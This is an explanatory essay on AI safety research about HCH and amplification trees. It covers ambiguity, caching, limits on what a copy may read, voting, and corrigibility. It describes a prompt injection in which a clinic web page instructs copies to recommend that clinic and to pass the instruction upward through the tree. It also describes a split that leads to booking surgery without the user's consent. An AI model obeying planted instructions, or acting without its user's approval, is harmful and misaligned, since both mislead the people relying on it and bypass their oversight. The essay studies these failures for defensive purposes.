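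In a real debate, a dishonest debater can exploit gaps in an honest debater's knowledge without using a single ambiguous word. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a very large number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, and therefore none at all. Each claim has only one meaning. The honest debater knows that at least one is false but doesn't know which to challenge.

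Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, but they could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they had been studying. They call these obfuscated arguments, which are long and have only a few wrong steps, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong. If one step out of 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it 2 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano had no solution when they wrote, and Barnes told Filan that they hadn't firmly established the problem by experiment.

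Cross-examination could also be useful in a tree where everyone is honest, because copies can shift the meaning of a word by accident. If models do the work, the system only has to save the parent's page as it was when the parent wrote the subquestions. Any child can then ask the saved parent a question, such as "Does 'people' mean a headcount?" Since the saved parent doesn't know which child is asking, it has no reason to tell one child to count heads and another to use full-time equivalents. If its answer varies when the question is repeated, the parent probably hadn't decided, and the question should go further up the tree.

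In a tree of people, another worker would have to answer from the old page and guess what the first worker meant. A tree also has no opponent who gains by exposing an inconsistency, so the designer would have to give some copies that job. If the parent wrongly took Hugh's "largest" to mean the most beds from the start, the saved parent will tell every child the same wrong thing.

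## Looking answers up in a shared table

A saved parent explains a word the same way to every child who asks. A shared table does this for whole answers, so every copy who asks a given question gets the same reply. Saunders described the most extreme version, the Lookup Table, alongside his Overseer's Manual. In it, Alice's team writes down 100 million questions that the team claims cover all human reasoning, along with the subquestions to ask for each one and some simple code to combine the answers. Wherever HCH would consult a person, the system looks up an entry instead.

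Saunders gave no sample entry, but one might look like this:

> Question: Which costs less over #1 years, #2 or #3?
> Subquestions: What does #2 cost over #1 years? What does #3 cost over #1 years?
> Code: Return the option with the lower cost. If the costs are equal, return "the same".

The labels are pointers, so this entry works for comparing glasses with surgery or one car with another. It also settles what "costs less" means, so everyone who uses the entry compares total spending over the period rather than only the purchase price.

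If each entry takes five minutes to write, the whole table would take about 8.3 million hours, or about 4,200 working years of 2,000 hours each. A team of 100 would need 42 years. In the same number of working hours, people could run the four-level tree described earlier about 275,000 times. Models could draft the entries, but a person spending only 30 seconds checking each one would still need more than 400 working years.

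Saunders expected that correcting the table's mistakes could also take a lot of work. He suggested making the table more robust by automatically adding misspelt versions of each question, along with a thousand questions that check for signs of trouble. Misspellings are easy to add because the right answer stays the same, but a second interpretation of a question needs its own entry, and someone has to think of that interpretation first.

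### Storing answers as questions come up

A milder approach, which Ought calls caching, is to start with an empty table and fill it as the tree runs. The system saves every response with the page that prompted it. Before it shows someone a page, it checks whether anyone has already responded to the same page, and if so it reuses that response.

Pointers make caching more useful. If a copy chose what to do without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that choice whatever the pointer contains. Ought gives the example of finding the length of a list. The steps are the same for any list, so people need to work them out only once.

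Caching also makes subtasks share one reading of a question. Suppose five subtasks depend on which hospital is the city's largest, and a copy who answers that question interprets it as Hugh meant it 80 per cent of the time. If a different copy answers it for each subtask, all five use the right hospital in about 33 per cent of cases. With caching, they all reuse the first answer, so the figure is 80 per cent. With three such terms, the figures are 3.5 per cent without caching and 51 per cent with it. But like a wrong glossary entry, a wrong first answer affects every subtask that uses it.

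The shared table works only if the copies consult it, and a copy who hasn't noticed that a question is ambiguous won't. If two copies look up the same ambiguity at the same moment, both may find no answer, so the system has to make one of them wait.

Caching fails when the same words need different answers in different places. Suppose a person in one branch of the tree is working out Riverside hospital's share of the city's jobs, and a person in another is working out what the hospital spends on each full-time post. Both ask, "How many people work at Riverside?" The first person needs the headcount, 7,400, and the other needs the number of full-time equivalents, 5,900. Whoever asks later gets the answer stored for the other.

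The table doesn't always cause this mistake. Exact copies of Hugh who see only the question would give both branches the same number anyway, so in that case caching only saves work. Caching does harm when copies can see more than the wording used for the lookup. If each child also receives a summary explaining what the answer is for, a new copy might give the second branch the right number, but a system that looks up only the question's wording will reuse the stored answer. Looking up the whole page, including the summary, would avoid the mistake but find far fewer matches, since two branches rarely have identical summaries.

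### Putting questions in a standard form

The designer can get more matches by having the asker copy into the question everything that affects the answer and nothing else. A form is one way to do this.

1. The asker fills in fields instead of writing a sentence. For staff numbers, the fields might be the employer, the sites covered, the unit, the date, and whether agency staff count.
2. If a field is empty, the system sends the form back.
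3. The system looks for an entry in which every field is the same.
4. If it finds one, it returns the answer with the form attached, so the asker can see which question the answer belongs to.
5. If it doesn't, it flags a miss. A copy then answers the question, and the system stores the answer.

The first branch's question becomes:

> Staff numbers. Employer: Riverside. Sites: main hospital only. Unit: headcount. Date: 1 January 2026. Agency staff: excluded.

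The second branch enters "full-time equivalents" as the unit. The system finds no match, and a copy looks up the right figure.

The second step catches ambiguities that the asker hasn't noticed, because an empty "unit" field makes them choose. Someone still has to think of the field beforehand, and an asker can still fill it in wrongly. A copy who thinks the largest hospital is the one with the most beds will enter "beds", but that choice is now written down where a parent can see it.

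The question's purpose shouldn't be a separate field. The asker needs it to choose the unit, but including it after that only prevents matches between branches that need the same number for different reasons.

Forms suit questions that recur, such as how many people work somewhere or what something costs. Nobody will design one for a question that comes up once, so many questions will remain in ordinary language. For these, Ought suggests software that learns when two questions probably mean the same thing. This could save a lot of work, but a false match is worse than a miss, because it puts a wrong answer into the tree without anyone looking at it, while a miss only takes up some of a copy's time. If one match in a hundred is false, and the tree of 121 nodes gets 60 of its answers this way, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The system should therefore treat doubtful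 matches as misses.

### Limiting what a copy may read

A table can cover every question only if something limits which questions people can ask. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as they can. In low-bandwidth oversight, they may read a question, or a reply to a subquestion, only if it belongs to a finite set. They can pass on anything else without reading it.

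The limit exists for security. Some inputs might corrupt the person who reads them, and designers can check a small set for this in advance.

A table could replace a person who works under such a limit if the designers showed the person every permitted input and recorded each response. Ought similarly wants the visible part of every workspace to have a fixed size, so that a finite list of responses describes what the person does. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many calls to a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth copies could.

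He reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe, and illustrates how little a copy could read in each case.

| What the copy reads | With 10⁸ inputs | With 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
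| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

The figures for typical English seem high. Ten words give 10⁸ possibilities only if about six words could plausibly come next at each point. If 100 words could, the limits would be four words and 15 words.

Alice's team would write a table of 10⁸ entries. A table of 10³⁰ entries is impractical to write, since a billion computers each writing a billion entries a second would need about 32,000 years. At that size, the table is only a way of reasoning about what copies could do.

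Christiano words this a little differently in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines drawing questions at random and asks how many draws it would take to find one that makes a person stop cooperating. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions would include no such question, "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰, and unsure in between. He had in mind a thoughtful AI researcher or futurist who had been briefed on the known problems, so the figures may be too optimistic for a crowd worker.

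He was therefore counting draws, while Saunders counts the members of a set. The two counts are related. If every permitted question has at least one chance in 10⁸ of being drawn, there can be at most 10⁸ of them, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. But those would be the most common questions, so some could be quite long, and they wouldn't include every six-pixel image. Saunders's equivalents are best taken as a rough guide to scale.

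Both numbers are intuitions, though Christiano thought the smaller one was easy to test. He estimated that at one question every 30 seconds, one person would produce about 200,000 a year and ten people would produce two million. Ten people would therefore need 50 years to produce 100 million. But he suspected that people trying to find attacks would succeed 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and two billion random draws.

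### Why small questions tend to be ambiguous

A limit on reading conflicts with most of the remedies for ambiguity described so far. Hugh's glossary of 200 words doesn't fit even the looser limit. Copies could open it one entry at a time, but they would have to know which entry they needed.

Christiano's way of measuring complexity shows that the conflict goes deeper. He wants each subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from, so that the copies at the bottom see only simple ones. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

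k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability of drawing Q at random. Common questions therefore count as simple. Half of the draws work by picking a random question and then picking one of its subquestions.

Suppose M questions all lead to the same subquestion Q′. Each of them has probability p and splits into N subquestions. A draw picks one of these M questions with probability Mp. Half the time it goes on to pick a subquestion, which is Q′ one time in N. So

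µ(Q′) ≥ Mp / 2N

Q′ is sure to be simpler than its parents if the right-hand side is greater than p, which requires M to be greater than 2N. If each question has 16 subquestions, more than 32 equally likely questions must lead to Q′. Anyone who sees Q′ then has less than one chance in 32 of guessing which question it came from. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one, but any similar definition would probably favour subquestions that reveal little about their parents.

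"How many people work at Riverside?" easily meets this condition because people could ask it for many reasons, which also makes it ambiguous. If the parent adds that they will divide the answer by the number of jobs in the city, the question becomes clear but also identifies the parent. A standard form seems a good compromise. The child knows what to count from "Unit: headcount", and many parents could have wanted a headcount.

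### Working out what a sentence means word by word

A copy who can read only a few words can't read a long question. Christiano's answer is meta-execution, in which the copies in the tree together work out what a question means and what to do about it, without any of them reading the whole question.

In Ought's description, whenever the system would have shown someone a page, it gives the tree a new task instead. The task is to decide what a person with that page should do, and the page itself is hidden behind nested pointers:

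> #1 = a question (first word: #2; remaining words: #3)
> #2 = a word (first letter: #4; remaining letters: #5)
> #4 = R

A copy can open as much of this as they need and pass the rest along. Each action in the original tree is now the result of another tree. If the original has 121 nodes and each node's action takes a tree of the same size, the total is 14,641 nodes, or about 3,660 hours of work at 15 minutes per node.

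In Saunders's *Amplification Discussion Notes*, Stuhlmüller asked what the tree should do with the command "Gyre a farbled bleg" if the person doesn't know the words, or doesn't look at them, but has access to data from which one could learn their meanings. Christiano suggested starting with "What's the meaning of the command?" That leads to questions about what each word means and which idioms and grammatical constructions the sentence contains.

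The answers would be much longer than dictionary definitions. The entry for "gyre" would be a large tree of facts, including what kinds of things gyre, what they do it to, when people say it has happened, and why someone might ask for it. Most of these facts would be irrelevant to any one command. Copies would find them by looking up definitions, or by proposing definitions and checking how well they fit the way people use the word.

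In the discussion of his *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai wanted to see the method applied to a sentence with a less obvious difficulty. The sentence said that "some of the undisciplined children" in a class couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. This could mean that only some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still, or that the undisciplined children generally couldn't. The reply proposed three steps.

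1. Split the sentence in two at every possible point.
2. For each split, ask for the plausible meanings of both halves and how plausible each one is. Copies answer by splitting the halves in the same way.
3. For each pair of meanings, ask what the two halves could mean together, and how plausible that is.

The full sentence has 20 words. If copies split every phrase down to single words and never reuse an answer, they ask for the meaning of a phrase 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) times. With caching, they ask at most 210 times, once for each run of neighbouring words. They still have to consider 1,330 ways of joining two phrases, and every pair of meanings for each one.

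Here the table handles ambiguity better than it did with the number of people at Riverside. It stores every plausible meaning of a phrase, and copies choose between them only after combining the phrase with those around it. But the reply conceded that the method might find only the first meaning of Wei Dai's sentence. To find the second, copies might have to search a very large collection of texts, or deliberately look for similar meanings that people could confuse with the first.

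Wei Dai also asked how such a tree would learn from its mistakes. Suppose one large subtree estimates how likely the first meaning is, another does the same for the second, and the tree picks the wrong one. Training adjusts a neural network automatically when its output is wrong. A programmer could check whether each intermediate result sounds right, but that takes the feel for language that the copies aren't allowed to use. Someone suggested tracing the error back from the correct answer to the part that should have been different. This seems workable for one wrong word, but hard for a plausibility judgment that depends on thousands of small contributions.

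Christiano thought that even images could be broken down this far. Saunders quotes him describing a game he had played three times, in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One debater says it shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears, and defends this by saying that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at 60 degrees. If the argument comes down to a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could classify the picture by following the same steps in reverse. The game helps illustrate the idea, but three informal rounds are weak evidence for it.

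### Is this hand-coded AI again?

Spelling out the meaning of every word is close to the good old-fashioned AI that Stuhlmüller compared Ought's approach to. Wei Dai had two main objections to it.

The first is that people know much more than they can put into words. Someone who translates French well may be unable to explain how, and may be able to use the skill only on whole sentences. Christiano accepted this. If no translator sees the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough steps the system may know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system could learn to use outside sources, including human experts.

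Wei Dai argued that the same loss also affects how copies understand questions. People with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous, so copies who see only fragments would take questions too literally and misinterpret them without realising it. He thought learning from outside experts wouldn't solve the problem. If the system consults them in large chunks, it risks corrupting them and then learning the corrupted version. If it consults them in small chunks, it loses the same knowledge as before.

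Christiano agreed that a small core of simple questions couldn't reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped the ability would develop as the tree grew, but knew of no core that would make this happen. Saunders replied that the copies would have help, so the question was whether a community of researchers, with plenty of time, could train someone to find the ambiguity with a team of assistants. He thought this was hard and might fail, and that experiments should decide whether it works.

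Wei Dai's second objection was that such training would amount to giving people a program to carry out. They would be "human transistors", and the program might as well run on a computer. One reply was that people can do more with a small input than hand-written code can. Another was that giving people instructions in ordinary language is easier than writing a formal program, although verifying what they will do is harder. Christiano's side considered a third reply more important, that a program far too slow to run can still be useful if a model learns to produce the same answers quickly.

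The reply about cost is the best of the three because it would apply even if the copies were only a table. Christiano thought that if amplification works at all, there is about an even chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand. Otherwise, it would use a messier core learned from people. Saunders wrote that with low-bandwidth oversight, humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that, instead of learning to reason from humans. Arguments for trusting HCH because its copies think like people therefore don't carry over, and Saunders became more nervous about the approach once he understood this.

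The reply also assumes that a model can learn every intermediate step, and Wei Dai doubted this too. In 2018, models could translate well, but as far as he knew they couldn't apply linguistics to work out a translation from first principles. A tree that has to translate by applying linguistics might then do worse than a model that learned to translate from examples. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on the method. Language models have since become much better at explaining grammar, which weakens the example, but the restriction still applies to any skill that is easier to learn than to explain.

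The 2018 training experiments only partly support the reply. The model learned to replace a large tree of hand-coded steps, but none of those steps involved working out what a sentence meant.

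## Judging whether the whole tree can be trusted

Someone who gets an answer from the root of a large tree sees very little of the work behind it, so they need some other reason to trust it. The tree can fail in at least three ways. Copies make random mistakes, a harmful text may turn a copy against the task, and a copy may split a question in a way that leads to a bad result even though every step looks reasonable. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing about the other two.

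### Outvoting random mistakes

Suppose the tree of 121 nodes succeeds only if every node is right, and each copy is right 90 per cent of the time. With one copy per question, the tree succeeds about three times in a million. If three copies answer each question separately, the majority answer is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2 per cent, and adding more copies raises this quickly.

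| Copies per question | One question right | All 121 right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 35% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 90% |

Using five copies per question takes 605 turns instead of 121, or about 151 hours of work instead of 30. This assumes that the five agree on which subquestions to ask. If each asked three different subquestions, and five new copies answered each of those, the tree would need 271,205 copies. The copies therefore have to vote on how to split a question before anyone works on the parts. Running the whole tree five times and voting at the end would be useless, because nearly every final answer would be wrong.

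In 2016 Christiano proposed a more careful form of voting, which he called reliability amplification. He had in mind copies who occasionally stop cooperating, as well as copies who slip up. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to watch the world burn. The procedure for a single decision is:

1. Three copies discuss the question for a while.
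2. Each of them proposes an answer.
3. Each of them marks every proposal they approve of.
4. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If each copy is bad with probability ε, the chance that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε², or about 0.03 per cent when ε is 1 per cent. It is more common for one copy to be bad and two good, and the outcome then depends on whether the good copies can recognise a good answer. If they can't, and the system picks at random, the overall chance of a bad answer is still 1 per cent, the same as without any discussion.

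Counting identical answers is simpler but works only when there is one right answer. Christiano imagines copies choosing at random among 100 possible answers, 99 good and one bad. If the copies can't recognise each other's good answers as good, the chance of a bad answer never falls below 1 per cent. Most subquestions in a tree have many acceptable answers, if only because people can word the same answer in different ways.

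Decisions that depend on each other are harder still. Three copies may each have a different good plan, but once the group takes the first step of one plan, the other two copies can't check or continue it unless the copy that made it has explained it. Christiano says the group therefore has to agree on a shared plan, which in a tree would be written on the page. Voting also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the good ones, because it can persuade them to agree with it.

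All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so voting makes a tree more reliable but less capable. Amplification does the opposite. Suppose a round of amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the error rate by R′, while a round of voting lowers capability by Δ and divides the error rate by R. Some mixture of the two improves both capability and reliability if

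Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

For example, amplification might add three points of capability and make errors ten times as common, while voting removes two points and makes errors a hundredth as common. One round of each would then add one point of capability and cut errors to a tenth of their original rate. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some real procedure meets this condition.

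### A million steps without a mistake

Voting has since worked on a very large scale. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to the model made one move and was given only the rules, the previous move and the current position of the disks.

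For each move, the system kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the right answer wins with a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The model made roughly one mistake per 1,000 calls. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, a lead of three leaves only about a 0.1 per cent chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle. The system made every move correctly.

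The stopping rule would also suit the tree of 121 nodes. If copies are right 90 per cent of the time, waiting until one answer leads by three gets each question right 99.86 per cent of the time and the whole tree right 85 per cent of the time. This takes an average of 3.7 copies per question. Asking five copies every time takes more work but gets the whole tree right only 35 per cent of the time, because it uses as many copies on easy questions as on disputed ones.

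Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses that were very long or in the wrong format. Once a response passed about 700 tokens, or around 500 words, its chance of being wrong rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in ten. They had first used software that tried to repair badly formatted responses, but discarding them left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. A tree could also discard replies that don't fit the requested form.

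The puzzle had almost none of the ambiguity that causes problems in a tree. Every prompt contained the full strategy, and each position had exactly one correct next move, so the system could count identical answers. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from devising one, and left the more open-ended work of devising plans mostly to future research. They also ran a small trial on multiplication problems, which likewise have one meaning and one answer. In this trial the model also split the problems and voted on the splits. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95 per cent of those with six digits.

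The hardest move, number 10,241, came closest to being a problem of interpretation. The prompt described each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last, but it showed this order only in an example. Some calls read one list from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top when it was disk 2. The system needed 18 rounds to settle the move, far more than for any other. The published samples include two wrong answers that make this mistake and propose the same move, but they counted as separate candidates because they write down the resulting position differently. The right answer won because more calls read the list correctly than made either version of the mistake.

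### Misreadings that every copy shares

Meyerson and colleagues state that voting works on the condition that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. An ambiguous question can easily violate this condition. Suppose 60 per cent of copies take "largest hospital" to mean the one with the most beds, but Hugh means the one with the most staff. A single copy gets it right 40 per cent of the time. Adding votes makes the tree more likely to choose the wrong hospital. A majority of five gets it right 32 per cent of the time, and waiting for a lead of three votes lowers this to 23 per cent.

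If every copy misreads the same 5 per cent of questions in the same way, a tree of 121 nodes has at most a 0.95¹²¹ chance of success, or about 0.2 per cent, however many copies vote. Nobody would see any disagreement on the misread questions to alert them to the errors. The 5 per cent may also be well within the error rate that the designers already know about. If copies are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the tree's chance of success under voting ranges from about three in a million to nearly 100 per cent, depending on whether they are wrong about the same questions.

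Designers can measure whether copies make mistakes independently by using test questions whose answers they know. Suppose two copies each get 100 of 1,000 such questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they should both be wrong on about ten questions. If half of each copy's mistakes are shared misreadings, they will both be wrong on about 53. Meyerson and colleagues made the same comparison on their puzzle. In two runs of 10,000 sampled moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full puzzle, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, until the system began discarding suspicious responses.

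When mistakes turn out to be shared, the designers can make the votes less alike. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that an unlucky wording misleads only some of the calls. Using different people, or models from different companies, should help too. These changes won't reveal a reading that only Hugh has in mind, so the test questions have to include some that Hugh has answered himself.

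### Text that turns a copy against the task

Christiano calls a message an attack if it makes a copy stop cooperating with the person they are talking to. It might be blackmail or a clever argument for sabotage. An argument that persuades one copy will also persuade nine more copies who read it, so all ten will vote for the wrong thing.

An attack can also spread. Suppose a copy at the bottom of Hugh's tree opens a clinic's website to find the price of laser eye surgery. The page contains an instruction that anyone who compares clinics must recommend this one and repeat the instruction in full to whoever asked. The copy obeys, and its parent reads the instruction in the reply. If the parent and each copy above it obey too, the instruction reaches the root after four replies. Each parent may also include the instruction in new subquestions, spreading it to other branches.

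Whether the notice gets that far depends on how alike the readers are. Suppose it works on half of all people and has to pass five workers, one at each level. If the workers are unrelated, it gets past all five about 3 per cent of the time. If they are copies of the same person, it does so about half the time, because either all of them fall for it or none do. But a large crowd is more likely to include someone who will fall for any given attack.

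A bigger tree is also more likely to encounter an attack, because its nodes read more text in total. If one text in a million is an attack and every node reads one new text, a tree of 121 nodes has about a 0.01 per cent chance of encountering one. For the ten-level tree with 88,573 nodes, the chance is about 8.5 per cent. Saunders thought this was why Christiano wanted to limit what each copy could read, even though the limit makes most tasks harder.

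*Universality and security amplification* explains how the limit is supposed to help. Suppose we can measure how complex a question is, and the simplest attack on one person has complexity kᴬ. Suppose also that a group can split any question above some lower level, k⁰, into simpler ones. If someone sends the group an attack of complexity kᴬ, the copies split it up before anyone reads the whole thing, and each sees only a piece too simple to do harm. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one person. If groups then consult other groups, the simplest attack should become more complex each time, until nobody could find an attack that works.

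Christiano recognised several gaps in the argument. It needs a better measure of complexity than the one he had, evidence that the simplest questions are all safe, and a way of splitting that always produces simpler questions. The copies also have to stay cooperative as a group, which doesn't follow from each being cooperative alone. Since a tree can run any computer program, a long text could contain instructions that the copies carry out together even though no copy reads them in full.

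On an ordinary task, a designer can get some of this protection by restricting the form of replies. If the copy who opens the clinic's website may return only a number and a currency, the reply can't include the notice. The price could still be false, and the copy who read the page may still be corrupted, but that copy can't pass the argument on.

Saunders saw uses for trees without a strict limit on reading. Designers might be able to make the final trained model resist attacks even if the people supervising it could not resist them. Or they might use such a tree only for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers worked on something safer. Either way, they would need to find out how far the tree could grow before it failed.

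Limits on reading also work only if nobody gets around them. Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving each step to a separate, narrowly focused agent makes it much harder for the agents to work together on something harmful. That may be true if the agents are separate, but whoever runs a tree of models should test whether the models are isolated from each other instead of assuming it.

### When every step looks reasonable

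Even honest copies who make no mistakes can do harm if they answer the wrong questions. To say what they should be aiming at, Christiano uses the word "corrigible". In *Corrigibility* (2017), he applies it to an AI system that helps its users to

- find out whether they built the right system, and correct any mistakes
- stay informed about what it is doing, and avoid unpleasant surprises
- make better decisions and work out what they want
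- keep effective control of their resources
- make sure that their AI systems go on doing all this.

The list doesn't require the system to understand its users perfectly. Saunders pointed out that Christiano never claimed his approach would keep a system from acting on misunderstandings. A corrigible tree can misinterpret Hugh's "largest hospital", as long as it tells him how it interpreted the phrase and lets him correct it.

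Saunders's example of a split that isn't corrigible starts with the question "What action does the user want me to take?" A copy divides it in two:

> What are the user's values?
> What action is best according to these values?

This approach can miss something Hugh cares about, even though it looks thoughtful. Suppose the question is what to do about his eyesight. One copy reads his notes and reports that he wants to see well without glasses, dislikes spending money and tends to put off decisions. A second copy uses this list to look for the best action, and suggests booking eye surgery at once and paying a non-refundable deposit so that he won't put it off. Nobody thought to list that Hugh likes to decide about his own body, so the second copy has no reason to ask him.

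The second copy treats a rough description of Hugh's values as if it were complete. The harder they search for the best action, the more likely they are to find one that looks good because of an error in the description. Suppose they compare 100 actions that Hugh would like equally, and their errors in rating them have a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated action will look about 2.5 points better than it is. If some of the actions are much worse than they look, those also tend to come out on top.

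A more corrigible split might include subquestions about what Hugh has requested, which options he could reverse, and what he would want to know before anyone acts. The copies would then return a comparison of the options and a question for Hugh, without booking the surgery. Both splits use much the same facts about him, but in this one the copies consult his judgment instead of predicting it.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano said that copies have to understand what kinds of optimisation cause the problem and avoid setting them off, which takes more than "being sensible". He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he expected things to go well mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory.

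Christiano also describes a subtler danger, that some ideas or habits may spread through a tree because they prompt copies to repeat them, even if they don't improve the answers. For example, confident-sounding replies may discourage parents from checking, so those parents may adopt the same tone. After enough rounds, whatever spreads best could influence the answers more than anyone's intentions do. He thought voting and limits on reading could probably prevent this, but found the problem complicated and confusing.

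Hubinger is fairly hopeful that HCH can avoid both problems. Since it consists entirely of people, and designers can control what those people do, he thinks designers should be able to ensure that all the optimisation comes from them. But he adds that the result depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. One objection is that human society also consists entirely of people and often does things that no sensible person would choose. Defenders of HCH answer that most mistakes by copies would only make an answer worse, since they wouldn't combine into a plan.

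### Whether small errors correct themselves

A large tree could not be trusted if any imperfect split could send it badly wrong. Christiano is optimistic mainly because he expects a roughly corrigible system to become more corrigible. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its users want still knows that they would like it to have a better one, so it will help them correct that idea and will try to make any system it builds closer to what they want. *Corrigibility* compares building such a system to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side does no lasting harm, whereas the usual fear is that it is more like walking on a balance beam.

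For a tree, this would mean that small changes in what the copies are trying to do needn't accumulate from one round of amplification to the next. As long as the copies remain corrigible despite a change, they will notice it and try to reverse it. The manual's rule about naming one's reading is a modest example, since it gives the copies above a chance to correct a misreading.

The argument assumes that the tree starts out in the ravine. Some researchers accept that the ravine exists but doubt that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences will put it there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced corrigibility to the discussion of AI, had a different worry: a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would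 be part of how the system reasons, rather than a principle it reconsiders.

This reply is more convincing for a tree of people than for a model trained to imitate one. People in a tree write out their reasoning, so others can check whether they are keeping Hugh informed. A distilled model may reach the same answers in some other way. Christiano acknowledged that if a model has to learn corrigible reasoning, it may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations. He gave about even odds that researchers could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it would be important in analysing AI systems.

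### How good the case for each version of HCH is

Saunders described his three versions of HCH to ask what would justify trusting each. In the Mechanical Turk version, the justification is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts, and has to write to other people in ordinary language, so someone can monitor the messages. One might expect the whole tree's reasoning to stay close to human reasoning, and so to reflect human values and avoid strange interpretations.

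Saunders thought this helped but wasn't enough. As such a tree grew, he would find it hard to trust that it wouldn't hand over control, deliberately or by accident, to an unsafe process. A reader also worried that misunderstandings would build up from worker to worker, especially in the Mechanical Turk version. Saunders agreed that this was a problem. He said that definitions and examples in a manual could deal with it, and that the people writing a table could do so by coordinating with each other.

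In the other two versions, the main reason to trust the system is that the members of Alice's team know about AI safety, can try to prove things about the system and can show that it works in practice. The table shows how each version would deal with the three kinds of failure.

| | Random mistakes | Harmful text | A bad split with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Several workers can vote | Workers have to resist it themselves | A worker has to notice it |
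| Lookup Table | The system applies entries exactly, but a wrong entry is wrong every time | Only listed questions get in | The team has to rule it out beforehand |
| Overseer's Manual | Workers can vote, and the team checks their work | The team can limit what Bob reads and test him on it | The manual can warn against it, and Bob may notice others |

Wei Dai objected that a table or a manual requires Alice's team to foresee every serious mistake in reasoning. To show what this approach gives up, he quoted Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey compared two ways of making advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted complete and principled theories of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey thought it more promising to train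 systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, an idea he got mainly from Christiano.

Dewey argued that such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. It wouldn't look for strange exceptions to exploit unless human reasoning led it to. It would also pick up rules of thumb and habits of checking that nobody could write down as a theory. These should protect it against problems that researchers hadn't anticipated, whereas a formal theory protects only against problems they have already solved. He called his arguments "pretty loose" but was about 75 per cent confident that research of this kind was more promising than MIRI's.

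Saunders partly agreed with Wei Dai but thought the team's task might still be easier than MIRI's, because a table, unlike a theory, doesn't have to be compact. The task would still require a way to correct anything that might go wrong in the reasoning, which he called tricky.

Wei Dai's objection is fair, but Dewey's original case for learning from people also works only if they endorse how the steps fit together, as well as the steps themselves. In Saunders's example about values, someone who checked each step separately would approve both, and the tree would still book Hugh an operation he hadn't agreed to. Checking steps separately would also miss the mistake of dividing full-time equivalents by a headcount. In a tree of small, isolated tasks, checking how the steps fit together may be nobody's job.

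The case for the manual is the strongest of the three because it can cover the problems that Alice's team foresees and still leave room for Bob to notice others. A strict limit on how much Bob reads protects him from harmful text, but it also makes him notice less, because it removes most of the information his common sense would need. For example, a copy who sees only "What action is best according to these values?" can't tell that nobody has asked Hugh.

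The team can make up for some of this by reviewing each split as a whole, with the parent's question, the subquestions and the answers side by side. The tree of 121 nodes has 40 splits, so at five minutes each, someone could review them all in a little over three hours. The ten-level tree has 29,524, which would take about 2,460 hours. For that tree, the team could check every split in the top four levels, where mistakes affect the most work, and a random sample of the rest. If one split in 100 is bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad split.
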